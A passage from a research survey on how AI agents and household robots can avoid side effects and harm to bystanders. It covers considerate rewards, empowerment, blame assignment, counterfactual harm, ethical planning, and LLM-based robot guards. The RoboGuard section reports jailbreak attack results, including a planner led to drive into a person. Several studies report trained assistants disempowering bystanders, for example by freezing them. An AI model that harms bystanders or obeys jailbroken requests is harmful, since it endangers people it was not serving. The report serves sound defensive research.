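| Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), which ignores improvements | Leaves it where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one of the agents |

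They tested the first version in a simulated kitchen, with both coefficients set to 1. For comparison, they gave another agent a bonus for its own ability to do the next task. This bonus resembles the future-task bonus but leaves out the imaginary second agent. Each entry gives the acting agent's extra steps first, then the next agent's.

| Scenario | No bonus | Bonus for own abilities | Considerate bonus |
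|---|---|---|---|
| Food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next agent has a peanut allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next agent is short and needs the salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next agent wants to bake cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two bonuses work equally well when both agents have the same abilities. In the allergy scenario, the agent that considers only itself wipes the kitchen down but doesn't disinfect it. In the salt scenario, it puts the shaker on a shelf that suits a tall agent. In the last scenario, both bonuses lead the agent to preheat an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps. The acting agent had correct information about the next agent in every case, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't test how well an agent can guess that information.

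The choice of α₂ matters too. In another test, two agents each had to make a box, one after the other, in a factory with only one key. With α₂ at zero, the first agent left with the key, so the second could do nothing. With a small positive value, the first agent returned the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. At higher values, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent, and the average reward of the two fell. Giving weight to one bystander can also harm another. An agent that gave a lot of weight to a gardener built a fence to protect the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

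The bonus may also lead the agent to prefer never finishing its task, because finishing brings it a penalty if others can expect only negative rewards. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen with the average version of F if γ is 1, every step gives the agent a negative reward and the agent is able to finish.

### What other people know

A person can lose an option because of what they believe. If a robot moves the dishes to another cupboard, the person can still get them but will look in the wrong place first. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes in what others know or believe that aren't part of the robot's objective. The robot might give someone a false belief or leave them not knowing where things are. Even a true belief can be unwelcome, for example if the robot reveals a surprise party.

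Their method replaces V(s′) in the considerate bonus with V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed so far. The person acts on these observations, but the results depend on the actual state. In five kitchen scenarios, the person couldn't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot.

| Scenario | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot allows for what the person sees |
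|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Task impossible | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet and the robot may knock over the warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three scenarios, the robot that accounted for what the person could see put everything back where it found it, and lost 4 points by doing so. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put all the items in the cupboard that was easiest for the person to reach. This would have been helpful if the person had known about it.

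The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the robot has no explicit model of beliefs. The person's false belief therefore counts against the robot only if it lowers the reward the person can expect. Someone who thinks deceiving people is wrong in itself would have to add a separate penalty, and the robot would need to represent people's beliefs to apply it.

### A bystander's influence on events

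The methods so far need a list of what other agents might want. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, avoid this by measuring empowerment, the strength of the link between an agent's actions and what happens later:

E(s) = I(the agent's next H actions; the state H steps from now), given the present state s

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. Suppose a person stands where four corridors meet and picks one at random. If each leads to a different place, the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot blocks two of the corridors, empowerment falls to 1.5 bits, because two of the four choices now leave the person at the junction. If the robot blocks all four, it falls to zero.

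This measure can detect a loss that reachability misses. For example, a passenger in a lift whose buttons don't work may still visit every floor if somebody else controls the lift, but has no influence over where it goes.

Yang and colleagues study an assistant that helps one user while a bystander goes about their own business nearby. They add up the bystander's empowerment over time, counting later steps for less, and call the total J. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

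J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant) > 0

Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions, again giving later steps less weight. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If η · δ > ε, the assistant disempowers the bystander. For example, ten extra choices (after discounting) that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits reduce it by at least 2 bits in total, so the bystander is worse off unless the other changes add 2 bits or more. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it makes clear that the outcome depends on how often the assistant takes such opportunities, which its objective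 affects.

To test this, they trained assistants in randomly generated 5-by-5 grids containing walls and movable boxes, with 100 layouts for each level of capability. One objective was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: maximising the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: helping with the inferred goal |
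|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a large difference for the more capable assistants but no significant difference for those that could move only adjacent boxes, even though the layouts were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The assistant that calculated the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because it assumed that the bystander would move at random. Assistants also did harm by failing to act. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant left the box where it was.

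The range of 27 to 96 per cent needs careful reading because the definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, relative to an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that affected the bystander only by chance might therefore score around 50 per cent, and most of the figures aren't far from that. The 96 per cent figure is much harder to explain by chance. The gap between the two objectives in the last row is the best evidence that a well-meant objective can make an assistant harmful to others.

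One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, and no formula can determine how much reward a user should give up for a bystander.

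### Guessing what others want

If a goal is missing from the designer's list, the agent has no reason to protect it. Klassen and colleagues warn that the agent might even disrupt that goal while preserving the listed ones. The designer could list every conceivable goal, but the planner would then have to solve each one, and some goals may conflict. The agent could also infer people's goals from their behaviour, but it would make mistakes.

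Using empowerment avoids guessing what other agents care about, but Alamdari and colleagues object that irrelevant features may affect a measure this abstract. For example, a person who can rearrange a hundred pebbles has many possible futures but doesn't care about most of them.

A test of other people's abilities, like an impact measure, can fail to detect the harm when a robot wakes a baby every night, unless somebody has listed "sleep until morning" as a goal. The considerate bonus can count lost sleep directly as lost reward. The designer must then compare different people's rewards, which Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge may be on very different scales.

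### Agents that act at the same time

The planning method and the considerate bonus both assume that the acting agent finishes before anyone else starts. This assumption holds for flatmates who cook one after another, but not for two people who cook at the same time. The planning method also considers only the next goal someone attempts, so it ignores how the second agent's actions affect a third.

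Because the test compares only the initial and final states, it also misses temporary harm. Klassen and McIlraith describe an agent that leaves the front door open while it is out buying groceries and locks it on its return. The final state is fine, but anyone could have walked in. They suggest adding up the differences from the initial state after every step, so that a plan that shuts the door on the way out scores better.

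Yang and colleagues let the bystander move at the same time as the assistant, but the bystander never adapts to being blocked. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, allow for mutual influence by treating every other agent's actions as noise that weakens an agent's control over its own future. They then look for an equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its empowerment by changing only how it varies its own actions. When two mechanically linked agents each maximised their own empowerment, they cooperated if their strengths were similar, but if one was stronger, it came to dominate. Having each agent look after its own options therefore doesn't reliably protect a bystander who is weaker than the robot.

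Engineers account for cars moving at the same time by assuming limits on what other drivers will do. Checking that a plan leaves other agents able to reach their goals in a kitchen would require similar assumptions about how people move around it, but nobody has agreed on any.

### Harms that no single agent causes

Two robots carrying large shelves through a warehouse corridor may block a person's way, even if either robot alone would leave enough room to pass. Each robot's plan passes the test when checked alone, so somebody has to examine the plans together and decide which ones should change.

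A natural measure of an agent's blame is how much better things would have gone if that agent alone had behaved as well as possible. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines this measure for single agents and for groups. The single-agent version can assign every agent zero blame for harm they cause together. If three robots each carry a large shelf into the corridor and any two shelves block it, no robot could have kept the way clear by itself, so each one's blame is zero.

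Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a method called RECON that always divides up the whole penalty. A central monitor first works out the penalty N for what the robots are doing together. For each robot i, it then finds Mᵢ, the lowest penalty that would result if only the things under that robot's control were different, such as the size of its shelf. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the blame is

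bᵢ = ½ · (N_max + N − Mᵢ)

blame of robot i = N · bᵢ / (sum of all the b's)

where N_max is the largest penalty possible. Suppose the penalty is 6 whenever two or more large shelves are in the corridor and 0 otherwise. With three large shelves, every b is 3 and each robot receives 2 points of blame. If the third robot has a small shelf instead, the first two each have a b of 6 and receive 2.4 points. The third still receives 1.2 points, although it did nothing to block the corridor. The formula solves the problem of zero shares by also blaming robots that made no difference.

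Each robot then replans with its share as a penalty. The task comes first, so the robot reduces the penalty only as far as it can without doing the task worse, and some joint harm may remain.

In simulated warehouses, kitchens and underwater sites, RECON reduced joint side effects more than the methods Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared it with, even when only half of the robots replanned. With 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, so it is better suited to preparing plans in advance than to checking each action. The researchers also tested a version that learns to predict blame in new situations, using two real robots making deliveries. The share of harmful states the robots encountered fell from 40 to 10 per cent with this version, but rose to 47 per cent with an adapted version of the considerate reward. The researchers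 explain that the joint penalties were smaller with so few robots, which made each robot less cautious.

RECON assumes that no robot does significant harm on its own and that the robots' tasks don't depend on one another. The monitor must also be given the harmful combinations in advance or learn them from people. A warehouse operator could provide a monitor for its own fleet. Delivery robots from several companies on the same pavement have no common operator, so the companies or the city would have to set up the monitor and agree on what it should penalise.

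## Defining harm by cause and by moral principle

A robot can wake a baby every night without changing the house or closing off anyone's options. Some philosophers and computer scientists who study causation conclude that an agent should check for harm directly, because changes and lost options are only proxies for it. The agent should determine whether its action would make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been and, if so, whether a defensible moral principle permits that.

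The main argument is that people care how an outcome came about. If one patient dies of a disease and another dies of the treatment, the final state is the same, but the doctor harmed only the second patient.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, who live or die as they would have without it. Treatment B cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. If B is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't, then among 100 patients:

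| | Live with or without treatment | Saved by treatment | Die with or without treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive in each row, so an agent that considers only survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour A because it never harms anyone.

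To express this preference, the agent needs a causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random factors. The agent uses what happened to infer the random factors, such as how severe this patient's disease was. It then keeps those factors fixed, changes the action and works out what would have happened instead. The harm done by action a is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given a, x and y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

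Here x stands for circumstances the agent can't affect, y is the actual outcome, and ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment. U measures how well off the person is, and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced. Because of the maximum, only cases where the person would have been better off under the default count as harm. Before acting, the agent averages h over the possible outcomes. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

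Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, which is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, and here that gain is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues change this exchange rate by subtracting the harm again, multiplied by a penalty weight:

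V = U − λ · h

Treatment A then scores 0.8 and B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers A for any positive λ. But the agent can still choose a treatment that sometimes kills. If B cured 90 per cent and killed 10 per cent, its harm would be 0.05, and the agent would prefer it to A as long as λ was below 2.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant penalised for variance never makes the clever trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. The penalty treats market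 swings as if the assistant had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and it never lowers Alice's expected return.

Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. A lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent.

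### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

Adjusting the rewards to avoid counterfactual reasoning can fail when conditions change. A designer could penalise a death after treatment B more than a death after treatment A, so that the agent chooses A, as doctors do. But if the treatments' effects were swapped, A would cure 80 per cent of patients and kill 20 per cent, while B would cure 60 per cent and have no effect on the rest. The agent would still choose A, because survival would still be 80 per cent for both and its data would look the same.

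Richens and colleagues call an objective of this type "factual", meaning that it is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. They call an action "strictly harmful" if another action would leave the person at least as well off on average with less expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, the way outcomes depend on actions could change so that a strictly harmful policy becomes optimal for that objective, even if the agent retrains under the new conditions.

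The theorem requires a default action and at least two others whose outcomes matter enough to the person that, for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. This condition rarely fails, though it would for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. The proof covers only single decisions in which no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Under the same assumptions, no strictly harmful policy maximises the harm-penalised objective V if λ is above zero.

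The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but not that such a change is likely. The harm-averse agent avoids the problem only because the theorem assumes the agent knows the correct causal model after the change. In the example of the switched treatments, the agent could not detect the change from survival rates alone.

### Harm as a fall below a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of well-being, d. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

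1. The person's well-being in the actual outcome is below d.
2. There is an alternative action such that taking the actual one instead caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a formal definition of actual causation. The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. The definition also lets the modeller hold some other facts at their actual values during the comparison, so it can identify a cause even when something else would have produced the same harm.

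They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the crash. His well-being is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, and the default is 1. The first condition holds because his well-being of 0.5 is below the default. The second holds because, if we hold fixed the fact that the two cars didn't collide, Bob would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence.

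The car therefore harmed Bob, but under Beckers and colleagues' definition it "strictly" harmed him only if the alternative would have left him at least as well off. Doing nothing would have been worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob claims that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the list of alternatives makes the harm strict. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which actions were available, but it doesn't settle the argument.

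The default level separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and consider this flexibility a strength. For example, people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can express their disagreement as a choice between two defaults. The definition covers only whether harm occurs, and a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends it to amounts of harm.

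The two definitions can give different verdicts on the same case. Beckers and colleagues raised the first example below, and Richens and colleagues replied with the other two:

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction | No harm if the default is to follow the guidelines; harm if it is to give no treatment | Harm |
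| Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her golf clubs; Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club | Alice did no harm | Alice harmed Bob |
| A thief takes Bob's money and a colleague who pities him replaces it | The thief did harm, if the calculation leaves out the colleague's response | No harm, if the default is what Bob had at the start |

Neither definition gives the expected answer in every case without some adjustment. Richens and colleagues have to choose the right default action and sometimes exclude causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Their own definition requires choosing a default level, and in the case of the thief the natural choice gives the wrong answer.

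The definition by Beckers and colleagues is also harder to compute. Deciding whether an action did harm is at least as hard as deciding whether it was an actual cause, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for a program to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues answer that relying on such checks rules out applications like their drug model, in which both the dose and the outcome vary continuously.

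### Judging a whole plan

Even with a definition of harm, an agent still needs a way to judge whether a particular harm is acceptable. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, turn six moral principles into tests that a program can apply to a finished plan. They extend classical planning with events that happen at set times without the agent's involvement, and with a number for how good or bad each action and fact is.

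The trolley problem, a standard thought experiment, illustrates the tests. A runaway tram is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In a second version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The five people count for 5 points if they live and −5 if they die, and the one person counts for 1 or −1. Pulling the lever is morally neutral in itself, while pushing the man scores −1. The agent's goal is that the five survive.

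| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state has a higher total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not have prevented any harm in the final state | No | No | Yes |
| Asimov's rule | No other plan would have prevented any harm in the final state | No | No | No |
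| Do no instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Double effect | It passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final total is above zero | Yes | No | No |

Pulling the lever passes four tests and fails two. To check whether the single death is a means to the goal, the program deletes that effect from the plan and runs the plan again. In the lever case, the five people still survive, but in the footbridge case, deleting the man's death leaves him on the bridge, so nothing stops the tram and the five die. Asimov's rule forbids every option, because under each one someone dies whom another choice would have saved.

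The do-no-harm test has to consider combinations of actions. Suppose a robot opens two valves, either of which would flood a cellar. Leaving out just one action doesn't prevent the flood, so a test that removed actions one at a time would not identify either one as a cause. The program must also try leaving out both. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets to try.

Lindner and colleagues prove how hard each test is to compute. The deontological test checks each action once, so its running time is proportional to the plan's length. The tests for do no harm, do no instrumental harm and double effect are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The utilitarian test and Asimov's rule compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which makes them PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself.

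Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint is stricter in one way than Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test, since it forbids damage that the agent later repairs. The do-no-harm test allows such damage because it checks only the final state. A designer who wants to forbid it can add a fact such as "someone was in pain", which becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

### Planning under an ethical theory

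A planner that checks only finished plans may have to reject many before it finds one that passes. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, instead build the moral test into the search for a policy π:

maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is the policy's value for the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the chosen moral principle. The principle is checked separately from the task value, so doing the task better can't make up for breaking the principle.

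They offer three simplified principles, each named after an ethical theory. Under "divine command theory", no action may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state. Under "prima facie duties", each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. Under "virtue ethics", the agent may take an action in a given state only if a moral exemplar has done so. All three can be written as constraints in a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

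Svegliato and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated car making three trips across a city. They measured the most travel time a moral constraint added from any state, as a percentage of the travel time without the constraint.

| Constraint | Loss in task value |
|---|---|
| Never drive above the speed limit | 15–20% |
| Also drive below the limit when there are many pedestrians | 21–28% |
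| Duties to drive smoothly and carefully, low tolerance | 16–24% |
| The same duties, high tolerance | 7–19% |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21–28% |
| Copy a cautious driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The unconstrained car drives 10 miles per hour over the limit whenever it can, so the first row is the time lost by not speeding. The last row shows that copying an exemplar can add a lot of travel time when the exemplar avoids the fastest roads.

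They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the same moral requirements in two ways. When the experts wrote the requirements as duties, every policy met them and was optimal for the task. When they adjusted the reward function instead, most policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Development took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with reward changes. Seven people is a small sample, but the result supports keeping moral requirements separate from the reward.

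In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extend the method to principles that explicitly account for each affected agent. In their simulation, two lanes merge into one, and a car with the right of way can either let another car in or keep going.

| Principle | Requirement | Behaviour as the tolerance τ rises |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | The other drivers' total prospects are within τ of the best the car could give them | Always lets others in below 1.8, sometimes between 1.8 and 3.8, never above that |
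| Golden Rule | No other driver's prospects fall by more than τ | Sometimes lets others in below 0.48, never above that |
| Veil of ignorance | The car's prospects differ by at most τ from those of any driver in the same situation, ignoring which lane each is in | No policy complies below 1.69; never lets others in above that |

A small change in the tolerance can matter as much as the choice of principle. In a version with a higher risk of accidents, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule when the tolerance was below 0.5. Nashed and colleagues see this as useful because it makes engineers reconsider whether the system should operate there. Under the utilitarian principle, engineers never get this warning because some action is always the best available.

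### Knowledge that no trial can provide

The most serious objection to counterfactual harm is that nobody can observe it directly. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so no trial records both outcomes for the same person. If 50 per cent of patients survive without a drug and 80 per cent survive with it, the drug may kill nobody who would have lived, or it may kill as many as 20 such people in every 100. Richens and colleagues suggest calculating an upper bound on the harm when the causal model is unknown. But treatments A and B have the same survival rates, so the bound is 20 in 100 for both, and the agent again cannot choose between them.

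Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by making the missing assumption explicit. They apply counterfactual harm to sequences of decisions and penalise the harm rate, which is the chance that the chosen action turns out worse for the person than a reference action. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / σ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρ·s·s′

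Here r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and s′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ between a person's two outcomes can't be estimated from data, so the designer has to assume a value. Suppose a new treatment has a mean outcome of 6 and the old one a mean of 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The new treatment is worse for 24 per cent of people if ρ is 0, for 16 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and for nobody if ρ is 1.

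Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ. They did so with a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, and a choice of four drug combinations. The ranges below cover ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalty weight 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
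| Penalty weight 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |
| Treatments recorded in the dataset | 3.35 | 38.3% |

The penalty cut the harm rate by at least half and the average outcome by 6 to 19 per cent, and the choice of ρ made little difference. However, Li and colleagues report the same harm rate of 26.8 per cent for the first policy at every value of ρ, although their formula makes the rate depend on ρ, so it is hard to tell how large the reduction is. The method also compares only the immediate outcomes of each action, so it can miss harm that appears months later.

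An agent deciding what to do next can use only its own causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore defines the harm of a decision with respect to the AI's internal model, so a check based on this definition depends on how accurate that model is.

### Principles that conflict

The trolley table shows that reasonable principles can disagree about a plan with a single action. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that developers could resolve conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several principles at once. But this requirement can leave the agent with no permitted option, as in the lever case, where the utilitarian principle forbids doing nothing and the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever.

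Ranking the principles avoids this deadlock. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) express an agent's values in temporal logic and rank them by priority, so a lower value matters only when plans are equally good on all the higher ones. The agent can then always pick a plan, but someone still has to choose the ranking.

These methods make a designer's moral choices visible, so other people can inspect and challenge them. A single reward function that mixes travel time with danger to pedestrians hides those choices. Defenders of the methods don't claim to have found the right principle. Nashed and colleagues describe their principles as equally plausible in advance and point out that every major ethical theory has serious counterexamples.

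### A number for everyone's well-being

Except for the simplest, such as a list of forbidden states, all these tests require a rating of how good or bad each outcome is for the people it affects. Lindner and colleagues could score the trolley problem by hand because it has only a few facts. In a household, someone would have to score a baby's lost sleep, a stranger reading a private letter, and a scratch inside a cupboard.

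Nashed and colleagues say that engineers must also model the other agents the plan affects, which takes considerable time. Deciding whom to include and learning what they value requires meetings with those people and expertise from outside AI. The researchers doubt that general surveys of moral opinion could replace this work, because the answers are not specific enough to the setting. A city could hold such meetings before it allowed driverless cars on its roads, but they would be harder to arrange for household robots, because each robot sold enters a different home.

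## Having a language model decide which dangers apply

A company that sells household robots can equip each one with a language model to work out which dangers matter in the room the robot is in, since the company can't review the hazards in every home itself. The model can draw on training data that covers kitchens, medicines, pets and small children.

People who favour this approach argue that danger depends on context. A knife in a drawer is safe, but a robot holding one could hurt someone it touches. A ban on touching people would stop the robot from helping anyone out of a chair, and a ban on holding knives would stop it from cooking. Taheri and colleagues prefer a conditional rule, "never touch a person while holding a knife", but hundreds of objects in a house might each need such a rule. *RoboSafe* (2025), a paper on guarding household robots, gives the example of switching on a microwave.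 The same command is harmless if the microwave contains food and dangerous if it contains a metal fork.

Turning a rule like "harm no one" into checks for a particular room takes broad everyday knowledge, and supporters argue that language models are the only software that comes close to having it. Most supporters still don't want the model to make the final decision. In several of their designs, a language model identifies the dangers and ordinary software then tests the plan.

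### Turning general rules into rules for one room

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, a guard for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works like this:

1. Before the robot is switched on, the designer writes a few general rules and lists the functions the robot can call, such as goto(place). The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
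2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of regions and objects. Links on the map show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object.
3. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives the rules, the functions and the map. It works through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and produces a temporal-logic formula for each. The program joins the formulas with "and" to make one specification.
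4. The program translates the planner's proposal into the same vocabulary, as a sequence of statements such as goto(region 1).
5. The program turns the specification into an automaton, as a shield's designer does, and feeds it the plan one step at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise the program withholds the plan and returns only the safety specification.

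Suppose the map of a house shows a kitchen, a hall and a staircase with a missing banister. From the designer's rule about hazardous areas, which doesn't need to mention stairs, the second model might write "always not goto(staircase)". A plan to visit the kitchen and then the hall passes, while a plan that ends on the staircase fails.

The second model doesn't receive the user's request, so the request can't jailbreak it, even if it jailbreaks the planner. Jailbreaking means wording a harmful request so that it gets past a language model's safety training.

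Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the step that tests the plan always gives a safe result, meaning one that satisfies the specification from step 3, whatever the planner proposed. They acknowledge that safety therefore depends on whether the second model's specification matches what the designer would have considered safe in that place. The robot also needs an accurate map.

The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Each behaviour had ten wordings and was tested in three simulated settings, giving 210 trials for each type of harmful request.

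| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, in plain words | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, with the most effective jailbreak prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak adapted to the guard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

The guard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92.3 per cent to under 2.5 per cent. An attacker who could inspect its workings succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The guard also had a perfect score on safe tasks, but this is weaker evidence because there were only ten, all of which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas.

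In tests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 jailbroken requests. Without RoboGuard, the robot had obeyed every one. In one trial, the planner's task was to find a person and drive into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule and let the robot explore. Once the robot's sensors added a person to the map, the second model wrote a rule that kept the robot away. A designer couldn't have written that rule in advance, because it names the place where the person happened to be standing.

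In simulation, unsafe plans got through because the second model had left out a rule or written a poor one. Some scenes, for example, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Written reasoning reduced the share of unsafe plans that got through in the office-building tests from 12.8 per cent to 4.3 per cent.

### Deciding whether to start at all

RoboGuard has to either accept or block a plan, but sometimes the right response is to ask a question. If someone asks a robot to bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom, the danger depends on what is in the bottle and who the person is.

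*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which examines a command before the robot makes any plan. Its framework comes from two ISO safety standards, one for personal-care robots and one for machinery. In this framework, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a hot surface, and a hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to a hazard.

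A language model first fills in a hazard matrix. It considers the command by itself, then adds the surroundings, then the person being served. At each of these levels it looks for four types of hazard:

- physical, such as burns and collisions
- psychological, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational, such as a load the robot can't lift
- consequential, where the action itself goes well but leaves something dangerous behind

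The consequential category covers much of what this report calls side effects. It includes leaving objects where people may trip over them and affecting third parties who never agreed to the task.

One sample command is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The command itself involves a liquid that can scald, and the surroundings might add other dangers, such as toys on the hall floor. The daughter could be a young child or an adult, and the model has instructions to report missing information like this instead of assuming the safe answer.

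The program then matches each hazard to a template that a person has written, which lists the conditions that would prevent harm. A fixed procedure makes the decision by going down this list and stopping at the first line that applies:

| What the analysis found | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Ask the user |
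| A hazard that matches no template | Defer until someone writes a template |
| Missing information that is critical to safety | Ask the user |
| A hazard of the highest severity that the model is unsure about | Ask the user |
| None of these | Authorise |

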